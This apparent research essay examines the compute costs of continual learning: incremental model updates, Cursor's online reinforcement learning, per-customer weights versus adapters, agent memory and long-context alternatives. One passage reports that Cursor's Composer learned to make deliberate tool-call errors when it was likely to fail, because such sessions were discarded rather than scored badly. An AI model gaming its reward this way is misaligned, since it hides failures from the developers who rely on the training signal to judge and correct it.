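The 2.6-fold saving depends on how often a company would otherwise retrain. The last of the seven models used only 220 billion tokens, so a company that needed a single model in 2024 could have trained it from scratch with half the compute used for the continually updated one. Continual updating saved compute because keeping a model current throughout those eleven years would otherwise have required repeated retraining. A company that retrains every two years would save compute and get fresher models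 by switching to monthly updates, but one that trained only two or three models in eleven years would have saved little or nothing.

Öncel and colleagues tested much smaller updates to models with far more prior training. They took six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, originally trained on 2 to 15 trillion tokens, and continued training them on newer web pages. Six billion carefully selected tokens worked nearly as well as 40 billion less carefully selected ones, and most of the benefit came in the first third of the continued training. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

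That average combines many gains and losses. Across 191 comparisons, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the new pages' web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest acted as built-in replay, which probably reduced the losses. The Llama models, which had seen the most text, generally learned less than the others, as one would expect if they were already close to the limit of what they could store.

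Öncel and colleagues recommend updating a model before training it to follow instructions, so a company that follows their advice has to repeat the instruction training after each update. The token counts don't include this extra training. The researchers also didn't train new models from scratch for comparison, so their results show that small updates can work but not how close the updated models came to the best available alternative.

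Counting tokens can also exaggerate the savings from choosing training text more carefully. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for selecting text to teach medicine to a model with 1.1 billion weights. A model trained on 1 billion selected tokens did better than one trained on 10 billion tokens that included replay. But selecting the text also took compute and ran inefficiently on the chips, so using a tenth of the tokens reduced chip-hours only by a factor of 3.9.

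### Training that never stops

If updates become cheap and safe, companies have a reason to make them constantly. The coding company Cursor already does this with its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected score only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

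Collecting the data for each new step took 1.5 to 2 hours, including the time to release the latest version. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. Multiplying these figures gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the main improvement was that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't accept.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user sessions, works out which actions users liked, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent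 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

Part of the effort went into correcting unintended behavior that the model had learned. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so those sessions never received a bad score. As a result, Composer learned to make such errors when it was likely to fail.

Cursor hasn't published the chip-hours for these updates, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose each cycle trains on 5 billion tokens and the model uses 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2.6 does. Recomputing the probabilities and updating the weights takes about 8 operations per weight for each token, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations per cycle. Running a cycle every five hours would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations a year, slightly more than the entire training of Qwen3-8B.

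Live learning saves the compute that a laboratory would otherwise use to generate practice answers, because customers' sessions supply them. But a company that trained on every token it served would still need about five times as many operations as for serving alone. Training on one token in a hundred would add only 4 per cent. The compute needed for constant training therefore depends mainly on the share of served tokens that the company trains on.

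The data also go stale, because reinforcement learning works best on answers from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to train soon after customers use the model. A company working this way needs some training chips all the time, and can't save up a year of sessions for one large run.

Other companies are moving towards frequent updates. Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2 based on use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), though xAI may not retrain the weights every week. Researchers have also tried designs that learn during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, describes Titans, a Google Research design in which a small memory network adjusts its own weights while the model reads, so every user's request includes some training. The largest Titans model in Google's experiments had only 760 million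 weights.

### One shared model or thousands of separate ones

Cursor pools what it learns from all its users into one model. A company could instead give each customer a separate copy that learns only from that customer. This can take far more training in total, because many of the copies have to learn the same things.

A hypothetical model has 30 billion weights and 10,000 business customers. Its developer originally trained it on 15 trillion tokens. In the pooled version, the developer selects 5 billion tokens of the customers' experience each month, adds 5 billion tokens of replay and updates one model. In the separate version, each customer's copy trains on 50 million tokens of that customer's experience and 50 million tokens of replay.

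| | Training tokens per month | Operations per year | Compared with original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.8% |
| 10,000 separate copies | 1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 80% |
| 1 million separate copies | 100 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 80 times |

Each separate update is a hundred times smaller than the pooled one, but there are 10,000 of them. If the customer base grows to a million, the pooled model may need little extra training, because it has already learned what most new customers would teach it, while separate training needs more computing power with every customer. Adapters would change these totals little if, as Öncel and colleagues found, they take as long to train as full updates.

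Pooling saves compute only where experience overlaps. If the shared model had to learn every customer's private procedures, it would need to train on all 1 trillion tokens a month, the same as the separate copies. Many businesses would also refuse to have those procedures taught to a model that their competitors use. A mixture seems likely, with common skills in the shared model and private details in notes or adapters. The forum post on Titans predicts that the first uses of learning in weights will be updates that a company computes in advance and shares among many users. Separate copies also cost more to serve.

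Copies of a model could each learn on the job and still benefit from what the others learned if developers combined them afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, thinks this may be harder than updating one user's weights but expects developers to solve it. O'Neill's results suggest it won't be easy, since merging just twenty facts into a model one at a time left it unable to answer most questions about the earlier facts.

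### Learning from use or training a new model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the work on plasticity, thinks the division between training and use is a mistake. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learns in advance is an approximation that it must keep correcting. They also call synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake".

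If AI systems keep learning while in use, training becomes a permanent running cost, but not necessarily a high one. One proposed target is a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700 watts. A billion such systems would still need 20 gigawatts.

The published experiments don't establish Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. In the image test, Dohare and colleagues kept training the network on the old objects along with the new ones so that they could study plasticity separately from forgetting. Their method preserved the network's ability to learn, but the test didn't address the separate problem of preserving old knowledge without replay.

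Patel reaches a similar position by thinking about jobs. He compares today's AI systems, which pass notes from one session to the next, to a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student tries once and writes advice for the next, but no amount of advice will let a beginner play well at the first attempt. Patel argues that AI systems will have to build up such skills in their weights, and that deployment will then become part of training.

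If models learned from their work with customers, a laboratory with more users would collect more experience, improve faster and attract still more users. Patel expects laboratories to release their best models sooner, because a model learns nothing from customers while it is only used internally. He also thinks they may subsidise customers who let them train on difficult work. Serving some customers would then be worthwhile even at a loss, so continual learning could increase the number of tasks models perform as well as the amount of training.

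Developers still have reason to do large training runs. An updated model keeps its old size and design, so a developer that wants a bigger network or a better architecture usually has to train a new one. Because algorithmic efficiency is improving as fast as the last section described, an old model soon becomes a poor base for new knowledge. Its early training can also have lasting effects. When Li and colleagues trained their model from 2013 on the data from all the later months together, it still scored slightly below the one trained from scratch.

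Cursor's live updates have improved its products between major versions, but they haven't replaced the major versions. The company can update Composer several times a day, yet its *Composer 2.5* attributes that version's improvement to more training, harder practice tasks and new learning methods. Cursor was also training a significantly larger model with SpaceXAI.

Each new base model adds to the computing needed for training, because changes to one model's weights don't fit a model of a different size or design. The developer has to keep the experience as data and train the new model on it again. Suppose a company collects the same amount of experience every month for three years and changes its base model every six months. It trains on 36 months of experience as it arrives. At the five model changes, it also has to retrain on 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months of earlier experience, which adds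 90 months. The total is 126 months, 3.5 times what it would have been if the company had kept one model.

That is close to a worst case, since a better base model may already include many of the lessons and the company can drop those that are out of date. For a pooled model, the repeated training would still take little compute compared with training the new base model. For thousands of separate copies, it could take more compute than the base training, which gives companies a strong reason to keep private experience in a form they can carry from one model to the next.

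## Continual learning and the number of tokens a task needs

Text is the easiest form of experience to carry from one model to the next because any language model can read it, but a model has to reread it in every session. Continual learning could reduce the tokens per task by removing some of this rereading. Whether it also reduces compute depends on how much compute the model needs to form and use the memory.

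### What an agent pays for forgetting

An agent without a lasting memory often has to work out the same facts again. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The database has deliberately unhelpful labels. A column named "vrf" holds the verified status, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent with a memory can work out the price format once, rather than every time a question involves prices.

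Wasted steps also increase the computation needed for later steps, because an agent usually sends its whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a session of 50 steps produces 100,000 tokens of history, but the model's input over the session totals 2.55 million tokens. Most of that input is read from the KV cache, which takes less computation than processing it again but still takes some. A session of 25 steps has a total input of only 650,000 tokens, about a quarter as many. Knowledge that lets an agent skip its early exploration can therefore reduce the total input by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of steps.

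### Context, notes and weights

Keeping the full record in the context requires no setup and loses no detail, but using it takes more computation as the record grows, and the record eventually fills the context.

Written notes are much shorter. The system has to decide what to write, which usually means going through the session again, and later has to find the right note. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) think notes are often the better choice for information that changes, applies only in certain situations, or may need to be inspected or deleted. They also argue that a system with better notes has not learned in the same sense as a model whose weights have changed.

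Training a lesson into the weights, into an adapter or into a specially trained KV cache takes the most compute at the start but leaves little or no extra text to process. *Write small, learn forever* (2025), a research post from the AI hosting company Baseten, calls the KV cache "read memory" and an adapter "write memory". An ordinary cache keeps every detail and grows with each token, while an adapter has a fixed size and keeps only what training has distilled. The post argues that even a tiny adapter has plenty of room because most sessions contain few lessons worth keeping, such as a corrected database layout or a preferred template. If the lessons are that small, they would also fit in a short note. Baseten also says it no longer knows whether adapters are the right approach to continual learning.

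### When training costs less than rereading

A simple calculation shows how often a model has to use some material before it is worth training on. By the rule from the first section, reading a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token. If training goes through the material k times, it pays for itself after r rereadings, where

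r × 2N = k × 6N, so r = 3k.

Training on material that the model can learn in one pass takes about as much compute as rereading it three times. If reading cached text takes a tenth as much compute as reading it fresh, the break-even point rises to 30 rereadings per training pass. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's price for cached text is a fortieth of its price for fresh text, which would imply 120 rereadings per pass, though prices are only a rough guide to compute. Providers usually delete unused caches within minutes or hours, so an agent that returns to a project the next day often has to process the text from scratch.

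One training pass is rarely enough. In the test by O'Neill and colleagues, the model needed 24 varied examples of each fact to remember even about half of the facts it had learned earlier. Generating those examples adds 2N operations per token, for a total of 8N.

| Training material | Rereadings needed, fresh | Cached at a tenth of the cost | Cached at a fortieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text itself, once | 3 | 30 | 120 |
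| The text itself, ten times | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 24 new versions, including writing them | 96 | 960 | 3,840 |

The table compares training with rereading the full text, but an agent can often read a short note instead. Suppose a 500-token note contains everything an agent needs from a 100,000-token manual. Training once on the manual takes as much arithmetic as reading the note 600 times. Training looks better when the material is too detailed to summarise, or when the skill is hard to put into words.

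The calculation also leaves out attention. When Llama 3.1 8B reads 100,000 tokens, attention takes roughly 1.6 times as much arithmetic as the weights do, so the total is about 2.6 times what the rule gives. Each token the model then writes takes about four times as much arithmetic as it would without the text in context. Training on short pieces of the text avoids most of this extra arithmetic, so it may reduce total computation much sooner than the table shows.

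Training also saves memory, since the cache of a long text takes up space for as long as the system keeps it. But if the model retains only 46 per cent of what it was taught and has to reread the text the rest of the time, the text must be needed about 209 times, rather than 96, before training saves compute overall. If the facts change before then, training uses more compute than it saves.

### Trained caches and learning while reading

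Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, tested a method that trains a small KV cache for each long text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first writes questions and answers about pieces of the text. Training then adjusts the cache until the model's predictions with the cache match its predictions with the relevant piece of text in its context. The questions were essential, because a cache trained on the raw text stored it almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model could do little with that cache except recite the text.

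The team used small Llama models and texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, including medical records, scientific papers and a textbook of Kalamang, a language with little written material. On average, the trained caches matched the quality of having the text in context and used 38.6 times less memory. That let a chip produce up to 26.4 times as many tokens a second when serving many users with different texts. The method also worked for the Kalamang textbook, which was almost four times as long as the model's context window. Training a cache did much less damage to unrelated abilities than training an adapter. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7 to 45.3 per cent as the team made the adapter larger, but only to 54.3 per cent with a trained cache.

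Training one cache for the 8-billion-weight model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, or 4 chip-hours. At a typical speed, the same chips could read a 100,000-token text more than a thousand times in that period, so avoiding rereading would hardly justify the training by itself. Most of the benefit comes from faster answering. At the full 26.4-fold speed-up, the cache saves as much chip time as its training used once it replaces about 4.2 chip-hours of answering with the whole text in memory. Questions about a popular legal database could easily require that much work, but questions about one person's project notes might not. The gain would also be smaller if all users asked about the same text, because they could share one ordinary cache.

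Models can also learn while they read. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limit a model's attention to the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model trains on what it has just read, changing some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Older text therefore affects its predictions mainly through those changes. The original training optimizes the starting weights to work well after these updates.

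In tests of models with 3 billion weights, the model processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, and predicted the text slightly better. Both models processed the same number of tokens, so the saving was in compute per token. At that length, full attention takes more compute than the extra training, so the model was faster even though the rule of 2N and 6N implies a slowdown.

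But the model lost many details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a 128,000-token text, the model found it 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for full attention. This would be a serious weakness in an agent that must remember file names or account numbers. The original training also took 3.4 times as long as with full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and developers do most of their training on short texts. The researchers hope to shorten the training by starting from an ordinary trained model. For the learning to last beyond one session, the operator would also have to save each user's changed weights.

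### Preparing notes in advance

A model can do some of its reasoning before anyone asks a question. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) split mathematics problems into background information and a question. The model received the background first and wrote notes containing inferences that might be useful later. It then received the question with these notes in place of the original background. On school-level and competition problems, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy as it did without the notes.

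Preparation also uses tokens, so the total saving depends on how many questions share it. With ten questions about the same background, the average weighted token count per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The weighting counts each token written after the question as ten written in advance, because fast responses use chips less efficiently. If, for example, 20,000 tokens of preparation cut the later work on each of ten questions from 1,000 tokens to 200, the weighted count per question would fall by the same factor, from 10,000 to 4,000. But the actual number of tokens per question would rise from 1,000 to 2,200. Chip time may well fall even so, since preparation can run in large batches at quiet times.

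The benefit was smaller in programming. The agent explored a code repository in advance and then had to identify which files to change for a new feature. Preparation reduced token use by a factor of up to about 1.5 at low budgets, but with a large budget the agent did better without it. The researchers measured only whether the agent chose the right files, not whether the code worked. Preparation was also less useful when the question was hard to predict from the background.

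*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested notes that an agent accumulates over many tasks. Before each task, the system finds the most similar past task and adds the lessons from it to the agent's instructions. Afterwards, the same model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes up to three short lessons from it, whether it judged the attempt a success or a failure. On a set of shopping tasks, the model's judgments were right only 72.7 per cent of the time, but accuracy between 70 and 90 per cent led to similar results.

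The team tested the system on WebArena, a set of 684 web-browsing tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents must fix problems in real software. The baseline was the same agent without memory.

| Test and model | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% → 48.8% | 9.7 → 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% → 53.9% | 8.8 → 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% → 46.3% | 8.0 → 7.3 |
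| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% → 38.8% | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% → 57.4% | 21.1 → 19.8 |

These step counts leave out two extra calls to the model, which judge each attempt and write the lessons. If each call uses about as much compute as a step, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the equivalent of 10.3 steps per WebArena task with memory and 9.7 without, so memory increased the average compute per task. But it reduced the compute per successfully completed task from the equivalent of about 24 steps to 21. Without the two extra calls, the figure would have fallen to 17. Memory also made each step slightly longer, because the agent had to read the lessons and discuss whether to use them.

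At Fable 5.2's prices, writing a 500-token note costs as much as reading 100,000 tokens from cache. An agent that writes notes after every task therefore saves money only if it uses them fairly often or they help it avoid some expensive mistakes.

### How well agents learn across tasks

A fair test has to separate learning from general ability, because a strong model can score well without remembering anything. Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculate

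gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent's gain is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves through experience, so an agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context was the best system across six kinds of work, from database queries and sales forecasting to poker. It had a gain of 25.4 per cent at an average cost of $30.40 per run. When the same model kept its own notepad instead, the gain was 18.2 per cent and the cost was $31.50.

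More elaborate memory did not always improve results. With GPT-5.4, plain context produced a gain of 20.1 per cent at $18.40 per run, while ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, produced a gain of 8.6 per cent at $62.80. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but Mem0, one of those systems, did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4 at almost the same cost, and the margins of error are wide.

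The agents often stuck to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. Some tasks changed halfway through, for example when a database migration renamed the tables, and what the agents had learned earlier then hindered them. None of the systems learned much in the epidemiology task, where misleading correlations seem to have distracted them.

Each sequence had only tens of problems, which favours plain context, whereas months of work would produce a far longer history. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may write and use notes better. The comparison is between ways of remembering, so it doesn't show that learning used fewer tokens overall than starting afresh.

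How much an agent can learn depends on how closely its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks. Some sequences were built so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks would be useful in later ones, while others were built without ensuring this. The related sequences showed clear differences between memory designs. In the other sequences, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in order generally helped, but the benefit varied widely across models and fields.

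Memory can do harm partly because a lesson from one kind of task may be wrong for another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed this in a code-repair test by showing the agent only lessons from the same family of tasks. With the same lessons and the same attempts, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger comparison, the separated memory scored 0.063 higher than a shared one and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning.

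Protecting old abilities can also limit new learning. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compared ReasoningBank with GEPA, which keeps rewriting one set of instructions, on Gemini 3.6 Flash. ReasoningBank's performance on other groups of tasks fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for GEPA, but it improved only about half as much on the group it was learning.

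Finding the right note can also be difficult. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) reports that agents answered correctly 68.3 per cent of the time when they used a simple search of stored text, and 93.3 per cent when the researchers supplied the right evidence. Merging or rewriting notes often obscured where a fact had come from, which makes it harder to tell whether the fact is out of date.

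### Very long context as a substitute

Since plain context performs so well, another option is to make it much longer. Epoch AI argues that this could allow continual learning, since a model with months of work in its context could learn from its earlier mistakes without any change to its weights. If an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image, 1 million tokens cover about half an hour of work and 10 billion cover eight months. Text takes far fewer tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that what a person reads and thinks at work amounts to about 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 35 million a year.

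Epoch AI names cost as a bottleneck and reports that Google DeepMind held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was too expensive. As a rough guide, at Fable 5.2's current rates, reading 35 million tokens once would cost $280, and reading them from cache would cost $7 at each later step. A 100-step task would cost almost $1,000 in reading alone, while reading 5,000 tokens of notes at every step would cost less than 15 cents. With 10 billion tokens, the first reading would cost $80,000 and each later step $2,000.

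These are probably underestimates for today's methods, because the prices are for much shorter contexts and attention takes more work as the text grows. Memory would also be a problem. Even if each token took up a tenth as much space in the KV cache as in Llama 2 13B, a year of one worker's text would need about 2.9 terabytes, which is all the memory of 36 H100 chips.

Models also use long contexts less well than their stated limits suggest. Epoch AI cites Vending Bench, a test in which models run a small vending-machine business and sometimes go badly off course, losing large sums well before their context is full. It suggests combining long context with preparation during idle time or with trained caches to compress the experience. Uncompressed context seems practical for days or perhaps weeks of text, but a year of it would be worth the price only for very valuable work.

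### How experience can add tokens

An agent that writes three 100-token lessons after each task will have 300,000 tokens of lessons after 1,000 tasks. Unless it fetches only the relevant ones, reading them could easily take more tokens than the exploration they were meant to replace.

Good memory can also make extra attempts at a task more worthwhile. Ouyang and colleagues had an agent attempt each shopping task five times and choose the best result. Without memory, the success rate rose from 39.0 per cent with one attempt to 42.2 per cent with five. With ReasoningBank, which also learned by comparing the attempts, it rose from 49.7 to 55.1 per cent. Five attempts take roughly five times as much compute as one, but an operator has more reason to run them when each attempt draws on past experience and produces better lessons for later.

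The larger effect may come from the size of the tasks people give AI. Epoch AI expects long context to help models take on work lasting weeks or months, which would require far more tokens per task than today's assignments. Suppose an agent new to a codebase uses 1 million tokens to fix a bug, and experience reduces this to 600,000. Its owner now trusts it to build a whole feature, which takes 5 million tokens but would have taken 8 million without the experience. The agent needs fewer tokens for any given task, but its average task now uses 5 million tokens instead of 1 million, so total use rises even if the number of tasks stays the same.

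## The cost of serving a different model to each customer

Separate copies of a model for each customer need more training. They can also take many times more chip time per token, unless the differences between them are small enough to fit in adapters.

### Why sharing weights saves chip time

As the first section explained, requests that use the same weights can share the time it takes to read the weights from memory. Epoch AI models a 72-chip rack that serves Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack reads them once for each token of the answer and once more for the prompt, which takes about 869 milliseconds in all.

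Each request also brings work of its own. Reading its KV cache at every step adds about 0.5 milliseconds over the whole answer, and its arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds, most of it for the prompt. The rack can do the arithmetic for the next prompts while it waits for memory, so the time for a batch of B requests is whichever of these is longer:

memory time = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

arithmetic time = 1.5B milliseconds

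The two are equal at a batch size of 869.

| Batch size | Time for the batch | Answer tokens per second | Chip time per token, compared with a full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 580 times |
| 10 | 0.87 s | 11,400 | 58 times |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 6 times |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 1.8 times |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | Equal |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | Equal |

Above 869, a larger batch only makes each user wait longer.

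Suppose ten customers each have 87 requests running on the rack. With one shared set of weights, the rack finishes all 870 in 1.3 seconds. If each customer has a full private copy, the rack has to read ten copies at every step, and the same work takes 9.1 seconds. The copies also fill 5 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory.

### The penalty for a lone user

The formula overstates the cost of serving one person. Kimi K2.6 is a sparse model, so it divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. With a single request, the chips read only the 32 billion weights in use, or 16 gigabytes instead of the full 500. That reduces the penalty from 580 times to about 20 times. Each extra request tends to need different experts, so in a batch of about 100 requests, the chips read nearly the whole model.

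Small batches are less efficient on real hardware than in theory. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to measured runs, it found that chips achieved only about 30 per cent of their stated memory speed and that every step had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. A single user wouldn't need a whole rack, because three of its chips have enough memory for the language model. On these figures, three chips serving a lone user would produce about 140 tokens a second, while three chips in a rack serving many users produce almost 17,000, about 120 times as many.

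Speculative decoding could reduce the lone user's penalty to a factor of perhaps 40. In this technique, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass, which can triple the speed of writing. These figures are rough because the delay may be shorter on three chips than on the larger systems measured.

### Who could fill a batch alone

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, the head of the chip start-up MatX, works out how large a batch has to be before arithmetic becomes the limit. A modern chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one weight. If the model used every weight for every token, 300 requests would keep the chip busy. A sparse model needs more, because the chip reads weights that many of the requests don't use:

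efficient batch size ≈ 300 × total weights / weights used per token

For DeepSeek V3, a sparse model, Pope puts the ratio at 8, based on the share of experts in use, which gives a batch of 2,400. The weight counts he quotes (37 billion in use out of about 700 billion) would give about 5,700. Epoch AI's figure of 869 for Kimi is lower because it includes processing the prompts, which uses much of the spare capacity. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents, Epoch AI finds that 130 requests are enough.

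In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel uses the estimate of 2,400 to suggest that serving an individual with private weights might be 100 or more times less efficient. A large company could serve its own version efficiently because its staff and agents generate thousands of simultaneous requests. He concludes that personal weights strongly favour big organisations economically, if learning requires updating the full weights and can't be done in adapters.

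Pope calculates that a batch of about 2,000 produces 128,000 tokens a second. From reports of token use at Meta, Epoch AI estimated that each employee accounted for about 1 million output tokens a day. If all of that use fell within eight working hours, about 3,700 such employees would fill the batch, and the chips would be idle at night. Heavier use of agents would reduce the number of employees needed. Long prompts would too, so private weights are more practical for a software company than for a business that mostly asks short questions.

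One person could also fill a batch by running hundreds of agents on the same problem. The agents could share a set of weights that keeps learning as they work. This would suit a few large projects, but most people's requests come one or two at a time.

### Adapters keep most of the saving

If what a model learns from a customer fits into an adapter with about a hundredth as many weights as the model, the chips can load the adapter with each request, much as they load the request's KV cache. They still read the main weights once for the whole batch, so they can process requests from different customers together. For this reason, the first personal updates will probably be stored in adapters, even if the model would learn somewhat more from full training.

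An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. A LoRA adapter adds a second, much narrower path:

output = xW + xAB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A is 4,096 by 16 and B is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,000 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many. An operator can add AB to W in advance, which removes the extra arithmetic but creates a full copy of the matrix for each customer. If the operator applies W and AB separately instead, every request in the batch can share W.

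The difficulty is that each request then needs a different A and B. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that first computes xW for the whole batch, then collects the right adapter for each request and computes all the small additions together. On eight Nvidia A100 chips, the program generated 441 to 446 tokens a second from a model with 70 billion weights, whether the requests all used the same adapter or each used a different one. A rival system generated 457 tokens a second with the bare model, but 21 to 25 when it had to process requests for different adapters separately. The overhead was larger on smaller models, at about 8 and 12 per cent.

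*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses storage by keeping all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copying only those the current batch needs onto the chip. The system uses the queue to predict which adapters it will need next, and it stores adapters and KV caches in the same pool of memory to reduce wasted space. On one A100 chip, a model with 7 billion weights handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When the researchers instead merged each adapter into its own full copy of the model, the chip handled 2.04 requests a second with 5 copies and ran out of memory with 100.

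### When adapters become expensive

Those overheads were small partly because few adapters were in use at once. Sheng and colleagues had 2,000 adapters available, but only those in the current batch slowed the chip down. Punica's batches contained at most 32 requests. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher overhead in a larger batch. With 256 requests, going from 8 different adapters to 128 raised the time per step from 36 to 80 milliseconds on Mistral-7B, and by a similar factor on a smaller model.

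Some of that slowdown is hard to avoid. A typical adapter for a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 84 megabytes on the chip, so 128 of them need almost 11 gigabytes, two thirds as much as the model itself. The chips have to read all of that at every step, and each adapter serves only a couple of requests. The rest of the slowdown came from software that set aside room for all 256 requests for each adapter. Sizing the work to the requests that used each adapter cut the time spent on adapters by 28 per cent.

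LoRazor also stops using an adapter partway through an answer if the main model can finish alone. With both changes, it handled up to three times as many requests as the standard software, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points. On one set of medical questions, it could drop the adapter after the first token with little loss of accuracy, but doing the same in mathematics and science reduced accuracy more.

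The overhead depends on how customers' requests are spread across adapters. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026), a study of 62 systems for serving adapters, cites one operator with over a thousand adapters, where the top five received more than 70 per cent of requests. Popular adapters add little overhead because many requests share them. If every person had a private adapter, nearly every request in a batch would need a different one, and the overhead would be higher. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapters, so researchers mostly invent the pattern of demand. The median system's main test used 20 adapters.

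Only three of the 62 systems were designed for sparse models, although many of the largest models are sparse. Adapters for these models can be much bigger, because each expert needs its own. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, compare sizes at a rank of 64:

| Model | Type | Model size | Adapter size | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Uses all weights | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
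| Llama 3 70B | Uses all weights | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Sparse | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 63 |
| Qwen3 30B | Sparse | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The last adapter is a tenth as large as its model. If a request's adapter doesn't fit in memory, the request has to wait, and the chips process a smaller batch than they could handle. In a test with 256 adapters and too little memory to hold them all, the slowest 5 per cent of requests waited hundreds of seconds for an answer to begin.

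InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate chips, which send their results back while the main chips work on the shared weights. This let the system accept about three times as many requests within the same time limits. Using a smaller rank also saves memory. At rank 16, the Qwen3 adapter would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, though a smaller adapter can store less.

### How much an adapter can learn

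If lessons from experience are too large or complex for adapters, providers again face the cost of serving a separate full model to each customer. Judged by storage capacity alone, adapters have plenty of room. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public adapters and found a median rank of 16. For a model with 8 billion weights, the median adapter would have about 42 million weights. If each can store 2 to 4 bits, as Marek and colleagues estimated for language models in general, one adapter could hold roughly 10 to 20 megabytes.

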